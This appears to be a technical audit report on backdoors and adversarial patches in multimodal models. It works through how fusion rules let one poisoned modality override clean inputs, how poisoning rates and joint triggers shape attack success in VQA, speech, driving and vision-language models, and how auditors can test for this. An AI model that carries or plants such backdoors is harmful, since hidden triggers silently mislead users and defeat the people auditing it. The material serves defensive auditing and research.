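The system converts each input into a set of features and then combines them. An auditor who suspects a backdoor in one input needs to know whether the clean inputs can outweigh it. This depends on the fusion operator, the calculation that joins the modalities, or, in late fusion, on the decision rule, which turns several separate predictions into one answer.

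### What one compromised modality can do

Concatenation places the features side by side and passes them to the next layer. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, work through a small case with a camera and a LiDAR sensor. If $a$ stands for the image features, $b$ for the LiDAR features, and $W_a$ and $W_b$ for the weights the next layer has learned, the fused features are $c = W_a a + W_b b$. An attacker who shifts the image features by $\Delta$ changes them to

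$$c' = c + W_a\Delta$$

The LiDAR features are still correct, but nothing in the calculation cancels the shift. It disappears only if the network has learned zero weights for the image features that shifted.

In cross-attention, each token of one modality computes a weighted average over the tokens of another. Token $j$ gets weight $e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$, where $s_j$ measures how well it matches the token computing the average. With 100 image tokens that all score 0, each gets 1% of the weight. If a trigger raises one token's score to 5, that token gets 60%, and at 7 it gets 92%. A small patch can therefore supply most of the image information passed to the other modality.

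A learned gate sets new weights for each input, so a system can, for example, rely less on the camera at night. But the gate usually computes these weights from the same features that the trigger has altered.

| Operator | What limits a compromised modality | What the auditor can record |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | The learned weights on its features | Change in the fused features |
| Cross-attention | Its share of attention, which a trigger can raise | Attention share per modality |
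| Learned gate | The gate value, which a trigger can raise | Gate value for every input |
| Late fusion, fixed weights | Its weight, if the system averages probabilities | Each branch's prediction |

### A late-fusion example

Suppose a system has two branches, each with its own modality, and one has a backdoor. On a triggered input, the clean branch gives the true class a probability of 0.90 and the attacker's target 0.05. The compromised branch gives the true class 0.005 and the target 0.99. If the compromised branch has weight $w$, the target wins when

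$$0.05(1-w) + 0.99w \;>\; 0.90(1-w) + 0.005w$$

which means $w > 0.85/1.835 \approx 0.46$. With equal weights, the target wins by 0.52 to 0.45. In general, if the clean branch puts the true class ahead by $D_c$ and the compromised branch puts the target ahead by $D_b$, the threshold is $D_c/(D_c + D_b)$.

Many systems average logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The difference between two classes' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here the clean branch favours the true class by $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$ and the compromised branch favours the target by $\ln 198 \approx 5.3$, so the threshold falls to 0.35. If the backdoor made the compromised branch favour the target by a million to one, the threshold would be only 0.17. When the system averages probabilities instead, the threshold falls only to 0.459 even if the compromised branch is completely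 certain of the target. An auditor should therefore check whether the system averages logits or probabilities.

A confidence-based gate can undo the protection of a low weight, but it doesn't always. Suppose the designers give the compromised branch a weight of 0.4, so that the true class wins by 0.54 to 0.43. They then add a gate that multiplies each weight by the branch's highest probability and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The compromised branch's weight rises only to 0.42, and the true class still wins.

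Entropy is another common measure of confidence, and it is low when a branch puts nearly all its probability on one class. If a third class takes the remaining probability, the entropy is 0.39 for the clean branch and 0.06 for the compromised one. A gate that divides each weight by the entropy raises the compromised branch's weight from 0.4 to 0.81, and the target wins by 0.81 to 0.18. Backdoor training tends to make a branch extremely confident whenever the trigger is present, so this gate gives the most weight to the compromised branch.

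### Adding a third branch

With three branches, the system can take the median score for each class instead of the average. Suppose the third branch is clean but uncertain, and gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the target 0.35. An equal-weight average of the probabilities picks the target by 0.46 to 0.44, while the median picks the true class by 0.40 to 0.35.

If only one of three branches is compromised, the median always lies between the two clean scores, however extreme the third score is. The true class is therefore sure to beat the target class if its lower clean score is above the target class's higher clean score. The median doesn't guarantee this when a clean branch is badly wrong.

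An agreement rule accepts an answer only if at least two branches output it. In the example, both clean branches output the true class, so the system returns it. If all three outputs differ, the system needs a fallback, such as asking a person or stopping the vehicle. An attacker may then use the trigger simply to force the fallback. With only two branches, an agreement rule can detect a conflict but can't identify which branch is wrong. The median of two outputs is also the same as their average.

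Both rules assume that the branches fail independently. Two branches that share an encoder could fail together, and a joint trigger could compromise two branches at once. The company's assistant could not use either rule as it stands, because its images and recordings pass through the same encoder and connector. The typed question also cannot replace a third sensor, because it rarely contains independent evidence about what is in the picture.

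### Backdoors in audiovisual action recognition

In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how the fusion stage affects a real backdoor. They trained separate video and audio networks to recognise actions in Kinetics-Sounds, a set of clips whose sound helps identify the action. They poisoned 10% of the training data and relabelled those clips as one target class. The eight video triggers included a patch and a blended pattern, and the two audio triggers were a quiet 800 Hz tone and a band of high-frequency noise.

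They then joined the networks in two ways. Their late-fusion version combined the two networks' logits. Their "early fusion" version, which is intermediate fusion in this report's terms, trained a new classifier on the concatenated features.

| Trigger | ASR, late fusion | ASR, intermediate fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 63.4–75.1% | 98.2–99.8% |
| Audio only | 71.0–77.9% | 92.2–93.7% |
| Video and audio | 99.3–100% | 99.8–100% |

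In the tests where only one modality's network was backdoored, late fusion stopped roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks, presumably when the clean network was confident enough in the right answer. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that a company could outsource training for the most expensive modality, train the others itself, and use late fusion as a defence. This would reduce the damage but would not be safe on its own, because more than 60% of the attacks still succeeded.

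The versions being compared also differ in training, not only in the fusion operator. Combining logits needs no further training, but the intermediate version trains a new classifier, which could itself learn the trigger if its training data contained poisoned clips.

The audio results show that a modality's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a backdoor in it will work. Without a backdoor, the audio network alone classified 49.2% of clips correctly, compared with 81.4% for the video network. Yet under late fusion, both audio triggers succeeded more often than seven of the eight video triggers. Han and colleagues' speech recogniser also showed a difference between a modality's weight in the task and its weight in the backdoor.

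Three of the video triggers (a lag of a few frames, motion blur and compression glitches) were faults that occur in ordinary footage, and they worked about as well as the artificial ones. An auditor who blurs the video to reduce its influence could therefore activate the backdoor by accident.

### Redundant sensors and camera-only attacks

Engineers often treat a second sensor as a safeguard. On this view, an attack through the camera should do limited harm, because the LiDAR should still detect a car and because LiDAR contributes more to 3D detection. BEVFusion-MIT, one of the detectors Cheng and colleagues studied, has a reported mAP of 33.3% with the camera alone, 57.6% with LiDAR alone and 66.4% with both.

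Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on six camera-LiDAR detectors that combine raw data or features, none of which had a backdoor. With full access to each model, the researchers optimised printed adversarial patches to make the detectors miss objects, and left the LiDAR data unchanged.

A one-square-metre patch on the back of a vehicle cut the vehicle's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 threshold the researchers used for counting a detection. This was a 79% drop, compared with 90% for a detector that used only cameras. LiDAR apparently helped a little, though the comparison is between different models.

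A larger patch on the road hardly changed the results of four of the six detectors, but it lowered mAP from 82.4% to 35.3% on BEVFusion-PKU and from 88.6% to 55.3% on BEVFusion-MIT. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image encoder. The two vulnerable detectors use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, so a patch on the road can affect the detection of a pedestrian elsewhere. When they retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional encoder, which works more locally, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. They recommend that encoder as a defence, but a map of sensitive areas is weaker evidence than repeating the attack on the retrained detector.

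In a physical test, the road patch reduced the average score for three pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. The researchers photographed the scene with a phone and paired the photographs with LiDAR data from an existing dataset, so they did not test a complete vehicle. They also did not test late fusion, but they expect its resistance to depend on the weights of the two branches, as in the example above.

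The study shows that a camera signal can pass through fusion and override correct LiDAR data. A backdoor could use the same route. Poisoned training might strengthen the effect, because it can increase the weights on the features the trigger activates, while an adversarial patch is limited to the model's existing weights.

The study does not show how often a backdoor would succeed. Its patches were optimised for each model, and a simple trigger may not survive alignment, as the ordinary attacks on Focals Conv-F showed. Direct evidence comes from *BadFusion*, in which Chaturvedi and colleagues also trained MVX-Net to miss marked cars. The model missed them 90% or 95% of the time, depending on how the training boxes had been altered, even though the LiDAR data was clean.

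### Training the fusion layers to resist one bad input

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the weakness in systems with three inputs, also using adversarial examples, and proposed a remedy. Simple voting did not help. When the outputs of three networks that recognise kitchen activities were averaged, an attack on any one input reduced accuracy from 27.6% to 0.0%. Each network had only a third of the weight, but the outputs were logits, which can grow without limit, so one network could still outweigh the other two.

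Their defence adds an "odd-one-out" network that compares the features of all $k$ inputs. It estimates the probability $o_i$ that input $i$ is inconsistent with the others, and the probability $o_{k+1}$ that all are consistent. The system also has $k+1$ small fusion networks. Network $e_i$ leaves out input $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ uses everything. The fused result is

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i$$

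If the odd-one-out network assigns a very high probability to the camera being wrong, nearly all the weight goes to the fusion network that doesn't use the camera. The researchers trained these parts on attacked inputs and kept the original encoders frozen.

| Task | Concatenation, clean | Concatenation, one input attacked | Defence, clean | Defence, one input attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car detection (average precision) | 93.5% | 1.6–14.3% | 90.6% | 85.1–89.8% |
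| Kitchen activities (accuracy) | 30.2% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 16.8–22.1% |
| Positive or negative opinion (accuracy) | 79.8% | 39.5–56.9% | 82.0% | 66.1–73.2% |

These gains held even though the attacker knew about the defence. The defence worked best for car detection, where a camera and two depth maps contain much of the same information. For kitchen activities, the inputs overlap less, and the odd-one-out network recognised only 66.8% of clean clips as clean.

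Yang and colleagues did not test backdoors. A triggered image whose features resemble the wrong class would conflict with the other inputs, so the defence might detect it. But the odd-one-out network was trained on adversarial noise, and a backdoor may produce much more natural-looking features. A joint trigger could also make two inputs indicate the same wrong answer. A contractor who trains the fusion layers could train the odd-one-out network to ignore the trigger. An auditor could test the defence by planting a backdoor in one encoder of a spare copy of the system and measuring how often the defence excludes that encoder.

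Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, proposed a method called VARMAT that gives more protection to the weaker modalities. It estimates the vulnerability of modality $m$ as

$$v_m = \lVert \nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L} \rVert \cdot \lVert x_m \rVert$$

where $x_m$ is the modality's feature vector and the gradient $\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}$ measures how quickly the loss rises as those features change. A modality with a gradient of 0.02 and features of size 50 scores 1.0, twice as much as one with a gradient of 0.05 and features of size 10. During training, VARMAT adds a penalty for large gradients, so the most sensitive modalities get the strongest correction.

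On a sentiment dataset, a standard attack that alters the features in several small steps reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 77.9% to zero. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples, kept accuracy between 55.8% and 63.8%, and adding VARMAT raised this to between 65.6% and 68.6%. The researchers' own attack, which concentrates on the most vulnerable modalities, was stronger, leaving accuracy at 53.6% to 58.9% without VARMAT and 58.2% to 65.0% with it. On a dataset of handwritten digits paired with speech, accuracy under attack never exceeded 15.2% with VARMAT, and in one setup VARMAT lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs from 67.7% to 62.2%.

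Most of these attacks altered features directly. When the researchers altered the inputs instead, one VARMAT model's accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 68.5% under the standard feature attack. The altered inputs could go beyond natural limits, so the 9.6% figure may understate the model's robustness. Still, an auditor should ask for results with real input files.

VARMAT's vulnerability score takes little compute and can help an auditor decide which modality to test first, but a low score does not rule out a backdoor in that modality. The gradient measures the effect of small changes to clean inputs, while a trigger may be a large, specific change that activates behaviour the gradient does not reveal.

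### Models that process everything as one token stream

Models that process text and images as a single sequence of tokens have no separate fusion layer to inspect and no explicit modality weights to read. There is little evidence on backdoors in these models. *Backdoor Attacks to Pre-trained Unified Foundation Models* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated a proof-of-concept attack on language and image classification tasks, and a more detailed study appeared recently.

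*Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first attack on models that generate both text and images. When a user's request for a picture happens to contain a common word such as "cool", the model includes a logo or political symbol in the picture. The picture's tokens then become part of the model's context, where they trigger matching text, such as praise for the brand. The image and the text support each other, which makes the message more convincing.

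An attack that poisoned 1% of the training samples reached an average success rate of 63.1% on JanusPro. On LIQUID, which has no separate encoders, an attacker with access to the model affected 55% of generations. Training on the image-text pairs in both directions reportedly weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's output, which makes the attack much less successful.

An auditor should test the two links in this chain separately, first by giving the model the suspected word and inspecting the picture, then by supplying a picture with the logo and reading the text. A filter on typed prompts would miss someone who uploads the picture directly. The study concerns what a model generates, so it does not show how a single-stream model would weigh a triggered image against clean text or sound that contradicts it.

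### Removing, swapping and contradicting inputs

If the system averages probabilities with fixed weights, the auditor can begin without a trigger. A branch with weight $w$ that assigns probability 1 to a wrong class can overturn any answer whose lead over that class in the remaining branches' combined output is below $w/(1-w)$. This limit is 0.33 for a weight of 0.25 and 0.67 for a weight of 0.4, and at a weight of 0.5 or more the branch can overturn almost any answer. The auditor can count the test samples below the limit to see how much damage each supplier's branch could do in the worst case.

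**Remove or swap one modality.** When an input produces a suspicious answer, the auditor should replace one modality at a time and repeat the test. Swapping in a clean image from another sample is usually better than using a blank one, because the model may never have met a blank image in training. The replacement should support an answer other than the suspicious one. For an image and a question, the results might mean:

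| After swapping the image | After swapping the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | The answer stays | The image activates the behaviour |
| The answer stays | The answer changes | The text activates it |
| The answer changes | The answer changes | Both parts are necessary |
| The answer stays | The answer stays | Either part is enough, or the cause lies elsewhere |

The last row needs a further test with both modalities swapped. Swapping one modality at a time is still useful when the attacker poisoned several, because Wang and colleagues found in *When One Modality Rules Them All* that triggers in only some of them can produce most of the effect. Testing images is also useful when the known trigger is text, because Wang and colleagues activated text backdoors in *Under the Skin* by changing only the image.

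The auditor should log every gate value on a large set of clean inputs, grouped by conditions such as daylight and darkness, then compare how the values change with test triggers and with harmless changes of the same size. If the camera weight jumps for a small sticker but not for a grey square, it should be investigated. For cross-attention, the auditor should log each modality's share of attention, which some run-time filters also use. Normal values do not rule out a backdoor, because a trigger can alter the features and cause harm without changing the weight.

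The auditor can test how the system handles conflicting inputs by pairing a clean video of one action with the clean sound of another and counting how often the system follows each. These counts give a baseline. If clean video overrides the sound in 55% of conflicts but video with a suspected trigger does so in 95%, the trigger has an effect beyond the system's usual preference for video. The same test on the company's assistant could use a photograph of a dog, a recording of a cat and the question "Which animal is this?" The auditor should repeat it with a photograph of a cat and a recording of a dog, and note whether the assistant mentions the conflict or silently picks one animal.

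## Measuring which modality carries the backdoor

An auditor rarely has time to test every input equally, so it helps to know which one could most easily carry a backdoor. The model's ordinary behaviour may be a poor guide, because an input that the model barely uses might still carry a trigger. *FlowHijack* found that adding the words "with cup" to a robot's instruction barely changed what the robot did, and concluded that a text trigger would probably fail. But when *AttackVLA* tested text and visual triggers in robot-control models, the text trigger succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.2% for the visual trigger.

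The two studies used different triggers and may have used different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But an auditor who measured only task weight, each modality's contribution to normal performance, could easily have neglected the text, so backdoor weight needs to be measured separately.

### Task weight: swapping one input at a time

To measure task weight, the auditor replaces one modality in the finished model's input with the same modality from another sample and records how far accuracy falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company's assistant answers 80% of questions about pictures correctly, but only 62% when the pictures are swapped and 30% when the questions are swapped. The drops are 18 and 50 points. Dividing each drop by their sum, 68, gives task weights of about 0.26 for the picture and 0.74 for the question.

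An average like this hides how much the weights vary between types of question. A model can guess the usual colour of a banana without the picture, but it needs the picture to count the people in a scene. The auditor should therefore calculate the weights separately for each type. When the auditor swaps questions, it also helps to replace a yes-or-no question with another yes-or-no question. Otherwise, accuracy falls partly because the model gives the wrong kind of answer.

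Training a new model without one modality measures how much useful information that modality contains, whereas swapping measures how much the finished model uses it. The results can differ if the model came to rely on one modality during joint training and learned little from the other.

### Backdoor weight: planting a harmless test backdoor

Han and colleagues measure backdoor weight by planting a backdoor through one modality at a time and comparing the success rates:

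$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_r(B_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathrm{ASR}_r(B_j)}$$

Here $B_i$ is a backdoor with its trigger only in modality $i$, $r$ is the poisoning rate, and $K$ is the number of modalities. An auditor can run the same experiment with a harmless output, such as the word "marigold" at the start of an answer:

1. Copy the system's components as they were before the final tuning, and repeat the tuning on trusted data with a few test samples added.
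2. Train some copies with the trigger in one modality, some with it in another, and some with both triggers together. Repeat each version from several random starting points.
3. Use several poisoning rates, including one low enough for some triggers to fail.
4. Test every copy with no trigger, with each trigger alone, and with both. Run the same inputs on a copy that has no planted backdoor.
5. Keep the copies away from the live system and delete them afterwards.

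The copies should have the same frozen and trained parts as the real system. In *BackdoorVLM*, one backdoor made LLaVA describe any picture containing a patch as the Mona Lisa. At 5% poisoning, it worked 45.7% of the time when the researchers trained only the language model, 85.6% when they trained only the vision encoder, and 98.4% when they trained everything. An auditor who trained the wrong parts would get a misleading weight for images.

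This experiment estimates how easily someone could add a new backdoor through each input, but it can't locate a backdoor already in the model.

### In VQA, the question dominates both

Han and colleagues tested five VQA models with a plain blue square in the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question. They chose the poisoned samples at random from about 443,000.

| Model | ASR, image trigger, 1% poisoning | ASR, question trigger, 0.01% | ASR, question trigger, 0.1% |
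|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 49.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| MFB | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| BAN 4 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| MCAN | 0% | 80.2% | 100% |
| MMNasNet | 0% | 98.8% | 100% |

The blue square in the image had no effect on four of the five models, even with about 4,400 poisoned samples. The trigger word in the question worked almost every time on all five with a tenth as many. Han and colleagues put the backdoor's weights at roughly 1 for the question and 0 for the image. They did not measure the weights for the task itself, but cite earlier research showing that VQA models rely mainly on the question.

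The image weight of zero applies only to this blue square. The models' object detector weakens solid patches, so a patch designed for the detector would probably have had a higher weight.

The two triggers also compete in BUTD. When Han and colleagues planted only the image trigger at 1%, it worked about half the time. When they planted both triggers together at the same rate, the image trigger alone never worked. BUTD could learn the blue square but did not when the word always came with it.

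### In speech recognition, the weights can differ

For the audio-visual speech recogniser, Han and colleagues again took the task weights from earlier research, which found that sound matters more than video. Their triggers were a small white square in the corner of the lip video and a spoken phrase over the first second of sound. The backdoor added the word "consider" to the start of the transcript. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

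| Poisoning rate | Audio trigger | Video trigger | Both triggers | Video's backdoor weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 57.85% | 88.17% | 91.22% | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 94.55% | 94.64% | 93.16% | 0.50 |
| 0.2% | 95.38% | 94.36% | 93.90% | 0.50 |
| 0.5% | 94.18% | 95.84% | 95.84% | 0.50 |

In this table, the researchers tested each model with the same trigger or pair of triggers they had planted in it. At a poisoning rate of 0.05% (23 clips), video's weight is $88.17/(88.17+57.85) = 0.60$ and audio's is 0.40. Video is therefore the more effective modality for the backdoor, even though it is less important for the task.

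This reversal appears at only one poisoning rate. At rates of 0.1% and above, both triggers succeed about 95% of the time and the weights are practically equal. Han and colleagues advise choosing a rate at which the success rates clearly differ. That is a sensible way to rank the modalities, but it makes the weights depend largely on the chosen rate. An auditor should report the success rates at every rate tested, because a single pair of weights would suggest that the weights are a fixed property of the model.

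Video's weight also depended on the size of its trigger. It was 0.52 when the square was one pixel wide and 0.60 when it was 5 or 20 pixels wide. If audio's success rate stayed at 57.85%, video's was about 63% at the lower weight and 87% at the higher one. Han and colleagues did not vary the audio trigger in this test, and a louder or longer phrase might have raised audio's weight. The results are a good reason to screen the lip video as carefully as the sound, though they don't prove that video is always the easier route.

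### Whether two triggers can be worse than one

Han and colleagues also claim that poisoning both modalities can weaken an attack. In the speech experiment, the two triggers together did about 1.4 to 1.5 points worse than either alone at 0.1% poisoning, and 0.5 to 1.5 points worse at 0.2%.

These gaps are too small to support a strong conclusion. The test set has about 1,082 clips, so 1.5 points is about 16 clips. Averaging over ten runs reduces the randomness from training, but every run uses the same test clips, and the paper gives no variances for speech. It also reports the result for both triggers at 0.05% as 91.22% in one place and 88.22% in another. That difference may be a typo, but it is twice as large as the gaps.

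A third experiment gives better evidence. Han and colleagues attacked a model that sorts social media posts about natural disasters into informative and uninformative ones. At 1% poisoning, the image trigger succeeded 95.3% of the time, the text trigger 83.2%, and both together 88.1%. The joint attack also trailed the image trigger by 4.1 percentage points at 0.5% poisoning and 6.1 at 2%. With 1,573 test posts, such consistent gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The absolute success rates are harder to interpret, because an unpoisoned model would also label some informative posts uninformative, and the paper doesn't report how many.

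*AttackVLA* found a similar gap. Its robots followed the attacker's goal 58.4% of the time with both triggers and 66.7% with the text trigger alone. In both studies, the joint result lies between the two single results, as if the weaker trigger had diluted the stronger one. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a test backdoor with both triggers is the worst case.

### A backdoor that single-trigger tests would miss

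A more important result comes from testing the triggers separately after planting them together. Here every poisoned speech clip contained both triggers:

| Poisoning rate | Audio trigger alone | Video trigger alone | Both triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0% | 73.48% | 91.22% |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 65.90% | 93.16% |
| 0.2% | 2.50% | 20.70% | 93.90% |
| 0.5% | 6.47% | 0.65% | 95.84% |

With very few poisoned clips, the video trigger alone usually activates the backdoor. At 0.5%, each trigger rarely works alone, but the two together work almost every time. An auditor who tried one trigger at a time on 100 clips would probably see six or seven successes with audio and perhaps one with video. These would look like ordinary transcription errors unless the auditor noticed that the same word kept appearing.

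The backdoor weights don't indicate this in advance either. At 0.5%, each trigger works about 95% of the time when planted alone, so the weights are 0.50 each. Those success rates come from separate models and can't be used to predict what one model will learn from both triggers at once.

Han and colleagues suggest that one modality suppresses the other, and that the effect grows with the poisoning rate. That explanation doesn't fit the last row of the table, where neither trigger works alone. The recogniser seems to have learned to respond to the two triggers together.

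A threshold might explain this. Suppose the recogniser writes "consider" when the evidence for it reaches 10 points. With few poisoned clips, it learns mainly the video trigger, which adds 10 points or more on most clips. With more poisoned clips, it learns both triggers, and each adds 6 points, so they pass the threshold together but not alone. No training clip contained only one trigger, so both outcomes fit the training data equally well. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation.

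### Trigger Modality Attribution and Cross-Trigger Interaction

In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang and colleagues propose two measures that combine the results for all four cases: no trigger, image trigger only, text trigger only, and both. Trigger Modality Attribution (TMA) divides the backdoor's effect among the modalities. Cross-Trigger Interaction (CTI) measures how much the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

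Let $v_0$, $v_I$, $v_T$ and $v_{IT}$ be the strength of the attacker's output in the four cases. Wang and colleagues studied an image-editing model, so they define strength as the output's CLIP similarity to the attacker's image minus its similarity to the normal result. For a model that outputs labels or text, an auditor can use the attack success rate instead.

TMA is a Shapley value, which in game theory is a way to share out a group's result among its members. It averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. For $M$ modalities, the share of modality $m$ is

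$$\phi_m = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_\pi \text{ and } m) - v(P_\pi)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $M!$ orders, $P_\pi$ is the group of modalities that come before $m$ in that order, and $v$ is the strength of the attacker's output when only the listed modalities carry triggers. With only an image and text, there are two orders, and the formulas become

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12(v_I - v_0) + \tfrac12(v_{IT} - v_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac12(v_T - v_0) + \tfrac12(v_{IT} - v_I)$$

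The interaction is

$$\mathrm{CTI} = v_{IT} - v_I - v_T + v_0$$

The two TMA values always add up to the joint effect, $v_{IT} - v_0$. The next table applies the formulas to three invented backdoors and to Han and colleagues' speech recogniser, using success rates in per cent. For the recogniser, the target word is assumed never to appear without a trigger.

| Backdoor | First trigger alone | Second trigger alone | Both | TMA, first | TMA, second | CTI |
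|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second trigger matters | 0 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Either trigger is enough | 96 | 96 | 96 | 48 | 48 | −96 |
| Both triggers are necessary | 0 | 0 | 96 | 48 | 48 | +96 |
| Speech, 0.05% (audio, video) | 0 | 73 | 91 | 9 | 82 | +18 |
| Speech, 0.5% (audio, video) | 6 | 1 | 96 | 51 | 45 | +89 |

TMA can't distinguish a backdoor that responds to either trigger from one that requires both, because it splits the effect equally between the triggers in each case. The sign of CTI distinguishes the two, so an auditor needs to report both measures. In the speech results, the backdoor shifts from responding mostly to the video trigger to requiring both triggers as the poisoning rate rises.

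### Collapse onto the text trigger

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to typed instructions, on photographs of faces. In one setting, 5% of the training samples had a white box in the picture and the invented word "mignneko" in the text, and the output the attacker wanted was a picture of a cat. TMA was 0.9532 for text and 0.0045 for the image, and CTI was −0.0086.

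The effect of each trigger alone follows from these three numbers. Rearranging the formulas gives $v_T - v_0 = \phi_T - \mathrm{CTI}/2$, and the same for the image. So:

- the text trigger alone has an effect of $0.9532 + 0.0043 = 0.9575$
- the image trigger alone has an effect of $0.0045 + 0.0043 = 0.0088$
- both together have an effect of $0.9532 + 0.0045 = 0.9577$.

Adding the white box to a prompt that already contained the word increased the effect by only 0.0002. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor modality collapse, in which an attacker plants triggers in several modalities but only some of them control the backdoor.

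Wang and colleagues interpret the negative CTI as redundancy or interference between the triggers. Redundancy is enough to explain it here, because once the word has produced the cat, the white box can add almost nothing, and the small effect it has on its own (0.0088) disappears.

They found text dominant in all 18 settings, which covered three pairs of triggers, three poisoning rates and two ways of poisoning the data. TMA ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 for text and from 0.004 to 0.14 for images, and CTI was always negative. The model could still learn the image triggers. When the researchers planted them without a text trigger, they succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the text triggers.

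The collapse was less complete for the pair that combined eyeglasses in the picture with the word "anonymous". At 5% joint poisoning, the published values imply an effect of about 0.22 for the eyeglasses alone and 1.00 for the word alone. The 0.22 is an average, so it could mean a slight change in every picture or a complete change in about a fifth of them. In one of the paper's examples, the eyeglasses alone activated the backdoor, so an auditor should not call this trigger harmless. In another setting with the same pair, adding the eyeglasses to the word increased the effect by 0.07.

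The clean training task may have exaggerated the collapse. The model received a picture and a caption and had to reproduce the picture. The picture contained everything it needed, so the image almost certainly had most of the task weight, although Wang and colleagues did not measure it. Linking a word to the cat would then have interfered very little with the clean task. A model that needs its instructions might behave differently, and so far the evidence comes from a single image editor.

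### Why some joint triggers collapse and others don't

Walmer and colleagues trained VQA models to respond only when both triggers were present, so collapse is not inevitable. The studies differ in what their models learned about single triggers from the training data. The table shows results for three systems. The LLaVA results come from one of *BackdoorVLM*'s tests of whether a trigger makes the model follow harmful requests.

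| System and poisoning rate | Triggers in the poisoned samples | Text or audio alone | Image or video alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (BUTD), 1% | Always both | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Speech, 0.5% | Always both | 6.5% | 0.7% | 95.8% |
| Speech, 0.5% | A random mixture of one or both | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| LLaVA, 1% | Always both | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| LLaVA, 1% | Both, plus single triggers with normal answers | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.3% |

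If every poisoned sample contains both triggers, the model can use whichever one is easier to learn, and in VQA and LLaVA that was the text. Walmer and colleagues prevented this with single-trigger negatives, samples that contain one trigger but keep their normal answer. Training on a mixture of single-trigger samples that all have the attacker's answer instead teaches the model that either trigger is enough.

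*BackdoorVLM* gives the most direct comparison because it ran the same attacks with and without single-trigger negatives. It has results for 34 combinations of model, attack and target behaviour. With negatives, 12 of them produced a clear joint trigger, which worked more than 90% of the time with both parts and less than 10% with either part alone. Without negatives, none did. (The benchmark counts only the samples with the attacker's answer, so its 1% means that about 3% of the data contained a trigger.)

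Negative samples don't help if the model can't learn the image part of the trigger. With a patch of random noise, LLaVA described the Mona Lisa 45.9% of the time when only the text trigger was present and 49.6% when both triggers were. Both rates are close to the 50% one would expect if the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of sample. With an optimised patch, the rates were 26.8% and 77.8%.

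Qwen2.5-VL, the other model in the benchmark, also learned to use the random-noise patch. With negatives in the training data, the text trigger alone produced the Mona Lisa 8.8% of the time, and both triggers together produced it 84.7% of the time. When the researchers planted the same patch as the only trigger, it worked only 3.0% of the time. So a patch that fails as the only trigger can still work as part of a joint trigger. One reason may be that the negatives doubled the number of training samples with the patch.

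*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still dominates with negatives, and that using images effectively in joint triggers remains an open problem. The first conclusion is right for LLaVA with the random-noise patch. The second underestimates what attackers can do, given the 12 cases in which the image was necessary.

Two results don't fit this account. Han and colleagues describe no correctly labelled training samples with only one part of the trigger, but their speech recogniser learned a joint trigger anyway. An auditor therefore can't rule out a joint trigger just because the training data contains no such samples. And in half of Wang and colleagues' settings, the training data included pictures with only the image trigger, paired with the attacker's output. These should have taught the model that the image trigger was enough, but text still dominated. They attribute this to text producing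 stronger and more consistent training signals, and to fine image details getting lost when the model aligns the two inputs, but they did not test either explanation.

### Text and image triggers in newer models

*BackdoorVLM* also compares text and image triggers planted separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each range covers the target behaviours the researchers tested, up to five per trigger.

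| Trigger | LLaVA, 1% poisoning | Qwen2.5-VL, 1% | LLaVA, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual word | 73.0–100% | 77.5–100% | – |
| Random-noise patch | 0.0–32.3% | 0.0–37.2% | 65.4–99.7% |
| Faint wave pattern | 0.0–31.0% | 0.0–34.6% | 66.1–99.8% |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 70.2–97.3% | 29.9–72.2% | 77.8–99.4% |
| Whole image replaced | 98.9–99.9% | 79.1–100% | – |

At 1%, the trigger word was much more reliable than the patch or the wave pattern. The image triggers had their highest rates on the harmful-request test, but the models sometimes followed harmful requests with no trigger at all. The word scored lowest at making the model call a car a banana. This was hard for every trigger, perhaps because the model has to change one concept and leave the rest of the answer intact.

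Small or faint image triggers appear to need more poisoned samples than a word does. The benchmark instead attributes the wave pattern's failure to the models' robustness against that kind of trigger, but the same pattern made LLaVA refuse to answer 98.8% of the time when the poisoning rate was raised to 5%. Image triggers that cover the whole picture already worked well at 1%.

More training does not always substitute for more samples. The researchers trained for up to five passes through data in which a word and a patch always appeared together. After one pass, the word alone triggered the backdoor about as often as the two together, while the patch alone had a success rate near zero throughout training.

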